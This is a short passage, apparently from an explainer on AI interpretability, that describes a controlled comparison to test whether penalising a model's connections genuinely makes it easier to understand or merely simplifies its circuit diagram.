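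A company could check for this by training two models on the same data with the same amount of computation, applying the penalty on connections to only one. It could then compare the models' abilities and ask outside researchers to predict the effects of switching off neurons in each. If the predictions were no better for the model with fewer connections, the penalty would have simplified the diagram without making the model easier to understand.
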